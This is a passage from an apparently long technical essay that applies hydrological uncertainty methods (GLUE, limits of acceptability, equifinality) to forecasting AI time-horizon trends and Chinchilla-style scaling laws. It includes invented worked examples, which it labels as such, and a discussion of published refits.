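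In *So just why would a modeller choose to be incoherent?*, Beven, Smith and Freer (2008) replied by making fairly small changes to Mantovan and Todini's hypothetical example, so that the assumed error model was no longer correct. The Bayesian calculation then produced "well-defined but incorrect" parameter distributions. However, when Smith and colleagues examined a number of informal measures, each had at least one property that might be undesirable. These measures might still do no worse than a formal likelihood whose assumptions are mildly wrong.

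Both criticisms are fair, but a forecaster can choose a measure between the two extremes. In their original paper, Beven and Binley let the user adjust the measure with a parameter. One way is to weight each curve by (σₑ²)^(−s). Setting s to n/2 gives the Gaussian likelihood, and a smaller s gives less weight to small differences in fit. A sensible value for s is half the number of independent pieces of evidence in the record. Nobody knows that number exactly, but it is more useful to debate whether 26 AI systems count as 10 or 20 independent ones than whether 0.90 is a good efficiency.

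Squaring the errors is also a choice. Beven and colleagues point out that Laplace worked out an alternative based on absolute errors in the eighteenth century. With absolute errors, a miss three times as large counts three times as much, rather than nine. A single odd measurement therefore affects the curve less, which is useful when a change of testing software can move one system's horizon by half. Absolute errors do not prevent stretching, however, because the likelihood still multiplies across observations.

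Another drawback of a formal likelihood is that it gives a bad curve a very small weight but never rejects it outright. Because the weights depend only on how the candidates compare with each other, the least bad curve still receives most of the weight when all of them fit badly.

### The scale of the error can decide the winner

Each of these rules adds up errors, so the forecaster must also choose a scale for measuring them. For time horizons, the two obvious scales are minutes and doublings. A curve that predicts 80 minutes for a system measured at 100 minutes is off by 20 minutes, or about a third of a doubling. A curve that predicts 4 minutes for a system measured at 1 minute is off by only 3 minutes, but by two doublings.

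In this invented example, the choice of scale reverses the result:

| | First system | Second system | Third system | Mean squared error, minutes | Mean squared error, doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon | 1 min | 10 min | 100 min | | |
| Curve A | 4 min | 12 min | 100 min | 4.3 | 1.36 |
| Curve B | 1 min | 9 min | 80 min | 134 | 0.04 |

Curve A fits about 30 times better than curve B when errors are measured in minutes, but about 30 times worse when they are measured in doublings. With many observations, a formal likelihood would make us nearly certain of whichever curve the chosen unit favours.

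A real comparison has the same problem. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani scored several curves on 15 leading systems by squared error in the raw horizon. The mean squared error was 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. The square roots are about 5 and 18, evidently in minutes.

They had chosen the S-curve to minimize exactly this error, whereas METR had chosen its exponential to minimize the squared error in logs. They acknowledge that the curves are "not directly comparable" and that comparing models this way "is not fair", especially since they scored every curve on the same data used to fit it.

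Another of their results shows how much the fitting method matters. They built a model in which a system's base ability and its reasoning ability each grow exponentially. METR's plain exponential is the limiting case in which reasoning contributes nothing, so if both had been tuned to the raw horizon, the more flexible model could not have done noticeably worse. But it scored 2,875, more than eight times worse than METR's curve, presumably because they had tuned it to success on individual tasks.

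The gap between 27 and 340 is therefore very weak evidence that growth is levelling off. It does show that a suitably tuned S-curve can closely match the most recent horizons when error is measured in minutes, since only those horizons are long enough to produce large errors on that scale.

When forecasting a horizon, it is usually better to score errors in doublings than in minutes, because errors in measured horizons tend to be proportional to the horizon. For example, if the human times for all the tasks were twice as long, every horizon would double, whether it started at two seconds or two hours. Scoring in minutes assumes that a five-minute error is as likely for a system with a two-second horizon as for one with a two-hour horizon.

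A reasonable objection to using logs is that they give GPT-2 and GPT-3 as much influence as the latest systems, although a horizon of a few seconds may be weak evidence about week-long projects. A forecaster who accepts this objection can allow more error around the early points, which is easier to inspect than a change of scale that reduces their influence implicitly. Hydrologists face a similar choice, because floods dominate squared errors in flow, while errors in the logarithm of flow give dry months more weight.

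### Limits of acceptability

Beven's own preferred answer is to stop averaging the errors and set a range around each observation before running the model. A curve is behavioural only if

Qmin < M < Qmax

at every observation, where M is the curve's value and Qmin and Qmax are the ends of the range. A curve that misses a single range is out, however well it fits elsewhere.

Inside the range, the simplest weight is a triangle. It equals 1 where the curve hits the observation Q exactly and falls in a straight line to 0 at each limit:

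- w = (M − Qmin) / (Q − Qmin) when M is below Q
- w = (Qmax − M) / (Qmax − Q) when M is above Q

For example, GPT-5's measured horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes. If the forecaster allows for an error of a factor of two in either direction, the range runs from about 1 hour 9 minutes to 4 hours 34 minutes. With a triangular weight on a log scale, a curve that passes through 3 hours gets a weight of 0.61 at this point, and a curve that passes through 5 hours is rejected. The triangle can be lopsided if the observation is more likely to be wrong in one direction.

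The forecaster then has to combine the weights from all the points, and Beven does not prescribe how. Multiplying them brings back the stretching of differences between curves. If one curve has a weight of 0.9 at each of 26 points and another has 0.8, multiplying gives the first 21 times the weight of the second, while averaging gives it only an eighth more. Averaging is more consistent with the reasons for using limits.

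Limits are attractive because they allow every candidate to fail. Beven's earliest example is a geophysics study from 1968, in which Press generated five million random models of the Earth's interior and required them to match the planet's mass and moment of inertia, the travel times of seismic waves, and 97 of the periods at which the whole Earth vibrates. Six models passed, whereas a rule that kept the best 30% would have accepted 1.5 million. Press discarded three of the six as physically implausible. The standard model of the day failed the tests.

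Limits also show where the accepted curves go wrong, which an average score would hide. The curves can all pass within the limits of an observation and still lie on the same side of it. Suppose every accepted curve runs below the four newest AI systems. No single miss is large enough for rejection, but the pattern suggests that the candidates lack a bend that is present in the data.

### When nothing passes

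Hydrologists have often found that every run fails. Beven describes a distributed river model for which all the parameter sets failed 10 of 13 limits. He also describes how Van Straten and Keesman, who modelled algae in Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, had to widen their limits by 50% "to accommodate the apparent structural error" before any run of their simplest model passed.

Teweldebrhan, Burkhart and Schuler (2018), in *Parameter uncertainty analysis for an operational hydrological model*, tested parameter sets against the streamflow record of the Nea catchment in Norway. They lacked the usual data for estimating the error in the record, so they assumed 25%. No parameter set stayed within the resulting limits at every observation, even after they widened the limits as far as they considered physically meaningful. They then returned to the original limits and lowered the share of observations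 at which a parameter set had to stay within them. They worried that strict limits would reject a useful model because of bad data.

Beven accepts that a modeller can always avoid rejecting every model by widening the limits, but insists on an explicit argument for widening them. The limits should come from reasoning about the observed and predicted quantities, not from the need to keep some models. Otherwise the method loses its main advantage, because widening the limits until a few curves pass amounts to keeping the best few, which can be done without any limits.

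Lowering the required share of passes is easier to defend, because even a true curve should sometimes fall outside the limits if they are ordinary 95% error ranges. With 26 independent observations, the chance that the true curve lies inside every range is 0.95²⁶, or about 26%, so the strict rule would reject it about three times out of four. With 1,000 observations, the rule would almost always reject it. If the errors are Gaussian, a forecaster who wants to keep the true curve 95% of the time under the strict rule needs limits of about 3.1 standard errors around each of the 26 points instead of about 2. This adjustment depends only on the number of observations, so the forecaster can make it before fitting any curves.

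### Setting limits for an AI trend

Limits for a trend in time horizons should start with sampling error, which is how much a system's estimated horizon would change if METR had drawn a different set of similar tasks. This error varies between systems, so each system should have its own limits.

The forecaster should then allow for revisions to the estimates. When METR changed its tasks and testing software, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 0.6 and 1.2 doublings, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 0.6. Limits much tighter than one doubling could therefore have rejected a curve over a discrepancy that METR later removed. Sampling error explains part of such shifts, so adding the full allowance for revisions to the one for sampling error would count some of the error twice.

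An error that affects all the systems needs different treatment. A systematic mistake in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. If the forecaster widened every range by that much, they could accept a curve that is too high at one point and too low at the next, which a shared error would not allow. It is better to draw a common shift at random, apply it to all the points, and test each curve against the shifted record. Beven recommends a similar method for river models, in which each parameter set is tested together with one possible version of the rainfall.

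For the newest systems, the lower limit can stay fairly close to the observation, but the upper limit should be much further away. METR's tasks don't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and a system that solves nearly all of them could have a horizon far above the estimate. However, these points have the most influence on whether the trend bends upwards, so a wide upper limit makes that harder to judge.

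The allowance for the difference between performance on METR's tasks and the capability being forecast is the hardest to justify. Beven uses the term "effective observation error" for a total that includes this kind of mismatch. Repeating the same tests cannot measure the mismatch. A forecaster needs this allowance to predict the automation of software work, but not to predict the horizon on METR's own tasks.

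Some observations also deserve less trust or less weight than others, and a forecaster should decide which ones before seeing which curves they rule out. *Concepts of Information Content and Likelihood in Parameter Calibration* proposes judging the information in each storm before running any model. For example, if more water left the catchment after a storm than fell on it, the data are probably bad. The paper warns that a modeller who waits until afterwards could end up dismissing every storm that the model failed to reproduce. In the AI record, results from two versions of the same model on the same tasks partly repeat each other, so together they should count for less than two independent results.

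If no candidate passes limits set in this way, the forecaster should report that and look for the cause, which may be a missing form of curve or an error in the measurements. More likely, too many will pass. Suppose the measured horizons doubled exactly every seven months for six years, matching METR's trend line, and the limits were one doubling on each side. A quadratic could stay inside those limits and still finish the six years with a doubling time anywhere from 4 to 31 months. Limits half as wide would narrow that range to 5 to 11 months. Real measurements are scattered, so fewer curves would pass, but limits wide enough to cover METR's past revisions may still allow both a sharp acceleration and a marked slowdown.

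## A worked band from five data points

This invented example is small enough to work by hand. Suppose someone measures the time horizon of the best AI system five times over two years, and the horizon doubles exactly every six months.

| Date t, in years | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 15 min | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h |
| Log₂ of the horizon in hours | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

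The forecaster wants the horizon at t = 3, two years after the last measurement. The base-2 logs of the five horizons lie on the line 2t, which reaches 6 at t = 3, so the central forecast is 2⁶ = 64 hours, about a week and a half of full-time work. The invented horizons double every six months, slightly faster than the doubling about every seven months that METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025. They also lie exactly on their trend, whereas real measurements scatter around it.

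### Scoring a curve

Take as candidates all straight lines and quadratics in log terms, and write each one as a departure from the perfect fit:

log₂ H = a + (2 + b)t + c(t² − 0.5)

The parameter a raises or lowers the whole curve, b changes the pace of growth, and c bends the curve. Subtracting 0.5, the average of t² over the five dates, keeps c from changing the curve's average level.

At each date the curve misses the measurement by a + bt + c(t² − 0.5) doublings. When the forecaster squares the five misses and averages them, the cross terms cancel because the dates are symmetrical around zero. The average of t² is 0.5 and the average of (t² − 0.5)² is 0.175, so

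mean squared miss = a² + 0.5b² + 0.175c²

The forecaster keeps a curve if its root-mean-square (RMS) miss, the square root of this number, is at most a cut-off r. A cut-off of 0.25 doublings allows a typical miss of about 19%. This cut-off corresponds to a Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.97, which looks strict.

At t = 3, t² − 0.5 equals 8.5, so the curve's forecast differs from the central one by

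shift = a + 3b + 8.5c doublings

Bending the curve affects the forecast much more than the score. A curve with c = 0.5 and no other departure has an RMS miss of 0.21 doublings, but its forecast is 4.25 doublings higher, or about 1,200 hours instead of 64.

### Straight lines only

With c = 0, the accepted lines are those for which a² + 0.5b² is at most r². To find the largest shift among them, replace b by v = b√0.5. The condition becomes a² + v² ≤ r², which is a disc of radius r, and the shift becomes a + (3/√0.5)v. The largest value of a weighted sum like this on a disc is the radius times the square root of the sum of the squared weights:

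largest shift = r√(1 + 9/0.5) = r√19 ≈ 4.36r

The smallest is the same number with a minus sign. Cooley (1993) used similar geometry in *Exact Scheffé-type confidence intervals for output from groundwater flow models*, taking the maximum and minimum of a prediction along a contour in parameter space.

| Cut-off, in doublings | Largest shift | Factor either way | Forecast at t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
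| 0.25 | 1.09 | 2.13 | 30 to 136 h |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 4.53 | 14 to 290 h |
| 1 | 4.36 | 20.5 | 3 to 1,300 h |

The cut-off clearly matters, as notebook.community's tutorial *Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE)* also shows by random sampling. It generates 100 noisy points around a known straight line, draws 4,000 candidate lines and keeps those whose efficiency exceeds a cut-off. With cut-offs of 0, 0.7 and 0.9, it keeps 509, 163 and 32 lines. The resulting "95%" bands contain 100%, 98% and 73% of the points, compared with 95% for ordinary regression. The tutorial concludes that a modeller can set the uncertainty to almost anything by tuning the cut-off.

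### Letting the curve bend

Now allow c to vary as well. Substituting w = c√0.175 turns the accepted set into a ball of radius r in three dimensions, and the same rule gives

largest shift = r√(1 + 9/0.5 + 8.5²/0.175) = r√431.9 ≈ 20.8r

Curvature contributes 412.9 of the 431.9 under the square root. At a cut-off of 0.25, the largest shift is 5.20 doublings, a factor of 36.6, so the forecast ranges from about 1 hour 45 minutes to 2,340 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

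Straight lines still give a narrower band than this when the cut-off is raised fourfold, from 0.25 to 1. The forecaster would have to cut r to 0.052 doublings, a typical miss of less than 4%, to bring the quadratic band back to the original range of 30 to 136 hours. Few people would claim to know any AI system's time horizon that precisely. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's confidence interval was 2.3 times the estimate, or 1.2 doublings above it. Even a cut-off of half a doubling would widen the quadratic band to between 3 minutes and 86,000 hours.

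The two extreme curves at the 0.25 cut-off look unremarkable over the period of the data:

| Date | Measured | Curve with the lowest forecast | Curve with the highest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15 min | 13 min | 18 min |
| −0.5 | 30 min | 34 min | 27 min |
| 0 | 1 h | 1 h 13 min | 49 min |
| 0.5 | 2 h | 2 h 8 min | 1 h 52 min |
| 1 | 4 h | 3 h 5 min | 5 h 12 min |
| 3 | Not yet known | 1 h 45 min | 2,340 h |

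The forecaster can also start from a forecast and find the best fit that produces it. *Likelihood based observability analysis and confidence intervals for predictions of dynamic models* (2011) describes a general version of this method, called the prediction profile likelihood. The forecaster fixes a value for the prediction, finds the best-fitting parameters that produce it, and keeps the value if the fit is good enough. In the example, a forecast of 1,000 hours needs a shift of 3.97 doublings. The best straight line that gives this forecast has an RMS miss of 0.91, and the best quadratic has an RMS miss of 0.19. The paper's threshold comes from a statistical distribution, so its intervals have a stated coverage, which a cut-off of 0.25 chosen by eye does not provide.

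Curvature is still important if the forecaster sets limits of acceptability instead of averaging the misses. Suppose every curve must pass within e doublings of each point. The forecast can then shift by up to 3e doublings for straight lines and 17e for quadratics. With e = 0.25, the lines give 38 to 108 hours and the quadratics give 3.4 to 1,220 hours.

In *Uncertainty modelling and analysis of environmental systems*, Keesman, Koskela and colleagues (2011) compared the two approaches on real data. They used a straight line in log terms to relate the sediment that Australian rivers carry to the area of their catchments. They ran GLUE with 100,000 parameter sets and kept the best 1%. They also mapped the set of lines that stay within a fixed distance of the measurements, and found that the lines' predictions spread more widely for very small and very large catchments. For a problem this simple,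 they recommend exact bounds or Bayesian inference, and suggest GLUE where the usual assumptions about errors are hard to satisfy.

### Ruling out a decline

The curve that gives the lowest forecast peaks at about 3 hours 40 minutes, eight months after the last measurement, and then falls. Since the best available system cannot get worse, the forecaster can reject this curve without more data.

The pace of growth at time t is 2 + b + 2ct doublings a year. If c is negative, the pace is slowest at the end, so a curve that never falls before t = 3 must satisfy

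2 + b + 6c ≥ 0

The lowest forecast that meets this condition comes from a curve that levels off exactly at t = 3, with b = −2 − 6c. Substituting for b leaves two quantities to adjust:

- mean squared miss = a² + 18.175c² + 12c + 2
- shift = a − 6 − 9.5c

Setting the first to 0.25² = 0.0625 and making the second as low as possible gives a = −0.085, b = −0.286 and c = −0.286. The shift is −3.37 doublings, so the lower end is 64 / 2^3.37, or about 6.2 hours. The upper end stays at 2,340 hours, because the curve that produces it never falls.

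The rule removes only about one in eight of the accepted quadratics if the forecaster draws a, b and c uniformly, but it raises the bottom of the band by a factor of 3.5. To raise it as much by requiring a closer fit instead, the forecaster would have to tighten the cut-off from 0.25 to 0.16.

Someone convinced that growth will not accelerate could apply a stronger constraint and reject every curve with a positive c, which would lower the top of the band from 2,340 hours to 136. Suppose instead that a sixth measurement, at t = 1.5, falls exactly on the trend at 8 hours. With the same cut-off, the band for all quadratics becomes 8.8 to 467 hours. Half a year of new data would therefore lower the top of the band less than a belief about acceleration would, but raise the bottom more than the rule against decline would.

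Constraints can improve a model when they come from real knowledge. In *Using expert knowledge to increase realism in environmental system models*, Gharari, Hrachowitz and colleagues (2014) divided a catchment in Luxembourg into wetland, hillslope and plateau, then imposed inequalities based on how each type of land should behave relative to the others. These constraints improved the performance of the models that distinguished between types of land. The rule against decline has a similarly good basis, but a rule against acceleration does not.

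### Shapes outside the quadratic family

The new lower limit of 6.2 hours also depends on the curve's shape. A quadratic cannot flatten abruptly, so it has to start slowing early, which worsens its fit. An S-curve can flatten faster. One with a ceiling of 5 hours, a growth rate k of 1.95 a year and a midpoint at t = 0.62 fits the five points with an RMS error of 0.20 doublings. It passes the same cut-off, never falls, and forecasts a horizon of just under 5 hours at t = 3.

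An S-curve with a ceiling of 8 hours fits even better, and as the ceiling rises the curve approaches the exponential, which fits perfectly. The five points therefore give almost no information about where growth would stop. METR warns that S-curves fitted to its own data could have "wildly different asymptotes" for the same reason.

At the other extreme, consider a finite-time singularity that becomes infinite exactly at t = 3:

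H = 0.89 · (1 − t/3)^(−3.98) hours

Its RMS miss is 0.14 doublings, so it passes by a wider margin than either extreme quadratic. If the forecaster includes this form, the accepted set has no upper edge. The same problem arises with real data. When *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted a finite-time singularity to METR's results, the estimated date barely moved from the range assumed beforehand.

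### From the outer edges to a weighted band

So far, every range has run from the lowest forecast in the accepted set to the highest. These endpoints mark the limits of what is still consistent with the record. In *Determining the range of predictions of a groundwater model*, Brooks, Lerner and Tobias (1994) searched directly for such limits, the best-case and worst-case predictions among all plausible parameter sets. In a real case, they found widely different sets that gave significantly different predictions.

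Few random draws land near the edges, so random sampling locates them poorly. With 100 accepted quadratics at the 0.25 cut-off, the highest forecast would typically be around 1,650 hours, well below 2,340.

GLUE normally reports weighted quantiles instead, such as the 5% and 95% points, which lie inside the edges by an amount that depends on how the forecaster samples and weights the curves. Suppose the forecaster draws a, b and c uniformly from ranges wide enough to include every acceptable quadratic. Let x be a curve's shift divided by the largest possible shift of 5.20 doublings. Since the accepted set is a ball, the density of curves at x is proportional to 1 − x², and 90% of the curves have x between −0.73 and 0.73. The band therefore extends 0.73 × 5.20 = 3.79 doublings either way, from 4.6 to 885 hours.

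Other defensible choices give different bands. For simplicity, the table leaves out the rule against decline.

| Treatment of the accepted curves (cut-off 0.25) | Forecast at t = 3 |
|---|---|
| Outer edges, all quadratics | 1.75 to 2,340 h |
| 90% band, equal weights | 4.6 to 885 h |
| 90% band, weights that fall to zero at the cut-off | 6.8 to 600 h |
| 90% band, half the total weight on straight lines | 7.2 to 572 h |

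Weighting the curves by Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency would give almost the same band as weighting them equally. notebook.community questions why GLUE uses both a cut-off and weights. It argues that all accepted curves should count equally if the cut-off really separates acceptable curves from unacceptable ones, and that there should be no cut-off if acceptability is a matter of degree. The objection is fair, but in this example the choice of weights affects the band much less than letting the curve bend.

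The sampling range can matter more than the weights. If the forecaster draws c only from −0.1 to 0.1, the outer edges narrow to 17 and 243 hours, and the quantiles must lie between them.

### When more data do not help

With a fixed RMS cut-off, extra measurements do not necessarily narrow the band. Suppose the forecaster had 1,000 measurements spread evenly over the same two years, all exactly on the trend. At the 0.25 cut-off, the quadratics would give a range from under half an hour to more than 10,000 hours, which is wider than with five points. The extreme curves miss badly at the ends of the record, where two of the original five points lie. Most of the 1,000 points lie between the ends, so the average miss of a bent curve falls and more curves pass.

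More scatter in the measurements narrows the band, which is equally strange. If the measurements vary around the same best-fitting trend with an RMS of 0.20 doublings, that scatter counts toward every curve's allowance, so a curve can depart from the trend by at most √(0.25² − 0.20²) = 0.15 doublings. The outer edges for quadratics then move in to 7.4 and 555 hours. With a scatter of 0.25, only the best-fitting curve would survive.

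A forecaster can prevent this by keeping only the curves whose mean squared miss exceeds the best curve's by no more than 0.0625. The range then returns to 1.75 to 2,340 hours, however noisy the record is. The forecaster still needs some model of the errors for the band to narrow as measurements accumulate.

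## Compute and data scaling laws: how many parameter sets fit

Scaling laws should be an easier case than the five invented horizons, because a laboratory can train dozens or hundreds of small models, measure the loss of each and fit a curve before it trains a large one. But the sample still covers a narrow range of compute, and the large model may need hundreds of times more than any model in it.

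The most popular formula is the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The term A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to limited training data. E is the floor, A and B are the amplitudes, and α and β are the exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated all five numbers together in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They used a penalty that grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones, so a few odd runs cannot dominate the fit. They ran the search from a grid of starting points and kept the best result.

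### Why the floor is so hard to estimate

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Small-Scale Experiments* that if the developer always makes the best trade, the formula depends on a single input, compute (C), and becomes L = E + K·C^−γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β).

Here are two invented curves of this kind, with C measured relative to the smallest training run.

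| Compute C | 1.5 + 1.5·C^−0.0555 | 1.8 + 1.2·C^−0.0753 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 100 | 2.662 | 2.648 |
| 10⁴ | 2.400 | 2.400 |
| 10⁶ | 2.197 | 2.224 |
| 10⁸ | 2.040 | 2.100 |

From C = 1 to C = 10⁴ the curves are never more than about 0.013 apart. If the measurements ran midway between them, both curves would fall within limits of acceptability of 0.01 on each side. At 10⁸ they differ by 0.06, which is only 3% of the loss, but the difference in compute is much larger. The curve with the floor of 1.8 needs about 7 times as much compute as the curve with the floor of 1.5 to reach a loss of 2.10, and about 20 times as much to reach 2.04.

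The curves agree because a record mainly fixes the height and the slope near its middle. At C = 100, both have a loss of about 2.65 and fall by about 0.064 for each unit of the natural logarithm of C. For any curve of this form the slope equals γ(L − E), so

γ = slope / (L − E)

With a floor of 1.5 this gives 0.064/1.15, or about 0.056, and with a floor of 1.8 it gives 0.064/0.85, or about 0.075. For almost any floor, some exponent and amplitude will restore the fit. The curves with floors of 1.5 and 1.8 can be distinguished only by their bend, which differs by the 0.013 already mentioned over four orders of magnitude.

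Even a curve with no floor fits tolerably well. The curve 3·C^−0.0242 stays within 0.022 of the curve with the floor of 1.5 up to C = 10⁴, and it predicts 1.92 at C = 10⁸. Real data can sometimes rule out a curve with no floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits curves with and without a floor to six language models from the Pythia family. Leaving out the floor changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error by almost a factor of ten. So the data can show that a floor exists but still constrain its value only weakly.

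The full five-number formula has the same problem. According to *Skaling* (2026), the floor is hard to estimate because the other coefficients "can easily shift to offset its value", so a wide range of coefficient values fits almost equally well.

Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, describe how an error in the exponent causes a larger forecast error with every further factor of ten in compute. If the exponent is off by 0.01, the predicted excess loss (the part above the floor) is off by about 5% two orders of magnitude from the centre of the record and by about 15% at six. Uncertainty about the floor adds to this error, and it is tied to the amplitude and the exponent. Zhao and Ren's illustrative band widens with extrapolation but holds the floor fixed, so it leaves out a large part of the uncertainty.

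Halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/γ) times as much compute, which is about 265,000 times for the curve with the floor of 1.5 and about 10,000 times for the other. The second curve seems to need much less compute to improve, but it has less excess loss left to remove.

A and B are awkward to draw at random because a sensible amplitude depends strongly on the exponent. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) uses noise-free artificial data to measure how sharply the misfit rises in different directions around the best fit. The steepest and flattest directions differ by 12 orders of magnitude, and the flat ones involve A and B. Independent draws would mostly fit very badly. It is better to draw the exponents and the loss that each term contributes at some run inside the record, then calculate A and B from those.

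### The 2022 fit and the 2024 refit

The best-known dispute over these parameters began when Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the original fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a published figure. They read model size and compute from each dot's position, and loss from its colour to a precision of about 0.01. After dropping five outliers, they fitted the same formula.

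| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| Amplitude A | 406.4 | 482.0 (125) |
| Exponent α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| Amplitude B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| Exponent β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Best tokens per parameter | About 70 | About 20 |

The two formulas look equifinal when compared on a small model, but their predictions differ for Chinchilla itself. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, both predict a loss of 2.53, because the refit's floor is 0.12 higher and its data term is 0.12 lower. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, these differences no longer cancel, and the original formula predicts 1.92 while the refit predicts 1.97.

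The 2022 values nevertheless came from a fitting error. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the prediction errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the search program stopped before it reached the best fit. One of their lead authors confirmed this. The paper also made the error worse by rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

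A better search would therefore have found a better fit to the same data, whereas equifinality remains even after a thorough search. But whether both parameter sets are kept also depends heavily on the measure of fit. After undoing the rounding, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the two sets of misses no longer looked strikingly different on a plot. By their formal likelihood, the refit was still better by 42 units on a natural log scale, or odds of about 10¹⁸ to one. That is less than 0.2 units per run over 240 runs, so a GLUE user with an informal score and a generous cut-off might well have kept both parameter sets.

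The refit also has considerable equifinality. The standard error of B is 62% of the estimate, largely because B and β rise and fall together. If β rises by one standard error, B must rise by about 60% to keep the data term unchanged at 20 billion tokens.

The best model size grows as compute to the power β/(α + β), and Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of only 0.454 to 0.455 for that power. Besiroglu and colleagues got an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. They calculated that the original precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated their interval by refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data. The interval was too narrow because the same premature stop left each refit close to where it started.

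*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeats the exercise with 115 runs decoded from the figure and gets an interval about 0.045 wide. The interval shrinks to roughly the published one if each refit starts from the best fit instead of starting afresh, a common shortcut. Similarly, a GLUE sample built by searching outwards from the best parameter set may look narrow only because the search stayed close to its starting point.

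The two parameter sets imply different model sizes for the same compute, since a model trained on 70 tokens per parameter is little more than half the size of one trained on 20. They also imply opposite trends in the best ratio of tokens to parameters as compute grows. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that this ratio is proportional to C^((α − β)/(α + β)), where C is compute. If compute grows 10,000-fold, the ratio more than doubles with the 2022 exponents and falls by about a fifth with the refitted ones.

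Loss is nearly flat around the best ratio of tokens to parameters, though, so a forecaster can get the ratio quite wrong and still predict the loss well. By the refitted formula, training at 70 tokens per parameter with Chinchilla's compute budget raises the loss by only 0.004, which about 17% more compute would offset.

### Keeping every good fit

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) use almost the same method for scaling laws as GLUE uses for rivers. They keep every parameter set that fits nearly as well as the best one and look at the full range of forecasts these sets produce. They call the abundance of such fits the Rashomon effect, a term from the statistician Leo Breiman. Unlike GLUE, their method gives the kept fits no weights and reports only the outer edges of the band.

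To find those edges without random draws, they rewrite the formula so that raising any parameter raises the predicted loss of every run in the record. The predictions at the lowest and highest corners of a box of parameter values then bound every prediction inside it. If those bounds are too far from the measurements, the program discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and tries again. This guarantees that no acceptable fit inside the search range lies outside the band, which sampling cannot do.

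On artificial data, they kept every fit whose score was within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the training range, estimates from two of these fits differed by a factor of 74.6 for the compute needed to reach a given loss. The 1% tolerance is strict, because for a curve with three adjustable parameters, 50 runs and independent Gaussian errors, the usual 95% region would include fits with a mean squared error up to 17% above the minimum.

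Mlodozeniec and Frei also took four published sets of real training runs and searched for parameter sets that matched each at least as well as the standard fitting procedure did. The compute implied for a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. These results are harder to interpret because the search was an ordinary one, without the guarantee, so the true ranges could be wider but not narrower.

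However, the standard procedure missed the best fit in all four cases. Its score was between 2% and 180% worse than the minimum, so a better search would remove some of that spread. On the runs from Meta's Llama 3, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than a grid of 3,125. The artificial example shows equifinality more clearly, while the real ones better show what a forecaster using standard software would get. Certifying bands for the five-number formula at such tight tolerances would have taken more computation than was available.

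These factors are large partly because the gap is measured in compute. Scaling curves are so flat that a small difference in loss always corresponds to a large difference in compute, as in the two-floor example. Compute is still the right unit for forecasting when something will happen. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, a 14-fold disagreement would shift the date by 1.8 years and a 146-fold one by 3.3 years.

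Lourie and colleagues tested whether fresh data would give the same curve. They fitted a curve to each independent sample of 128 runs, on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data, but the estimated floors varied widely. This variation came from ordinary sampling error, not from a choice of tolerance.

The choice of floor can even change which of two designs comes out ahead. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network manageable. With a separate floor for each design, the one with the layers after each block eventually came out ahead, at scales beyond those tested, but with a shared floor the other design stayed ahead throughout. They trusted the result near the data, where this other design was better.

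### What the training runs can and cannot separate

More runs do not help if they all vary in the same way. Suppose a laboratory always uses k tokens per parameter, so that D = kN, and suppose the two exponents are equal. The formula becomes

L = E + (A + B/k^α) / N^α

The runs then determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately. In practice the exponents are only nearly equal, as in the refit. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) analyzes this case and finds that the data can barely separate A and B, and that separating them gets rapidly harder as the exponents approach each other.

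This matters because developers have changed the ratio of tokens to parameters enormously, and future models may differ too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists about 1.7 tokens per parameter for GPT-3, 20 for Chinchilla and about 1,875 for the smallest Llama 3 model. A ratio of 20 minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, but developers go far above it because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

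Two parameter sets can agree exactly on every run at 20 tokens per parameter even if one attributes half the excess loss to limited data and the other only a quarter. With exponents of 0.35, going to 1,875 tokens per parameter at the same model size cuts the data term to about a fifth, so the first set predicts that 60% of the excess loss will remain and the second predicts 80%. A few training runs at ratios far from 20 would show which set is right, and would cost much less than one large run.

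### Newer formulas

The formula itself may be the problem. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found that the Chinchilla formula described the full set of original runs well. When they fitted it only to the lower-compute runs and used it to predict the higher-compute ones, across a 50-fold gap in compute, its predictions got worse, and they worsened further as the gap widened.

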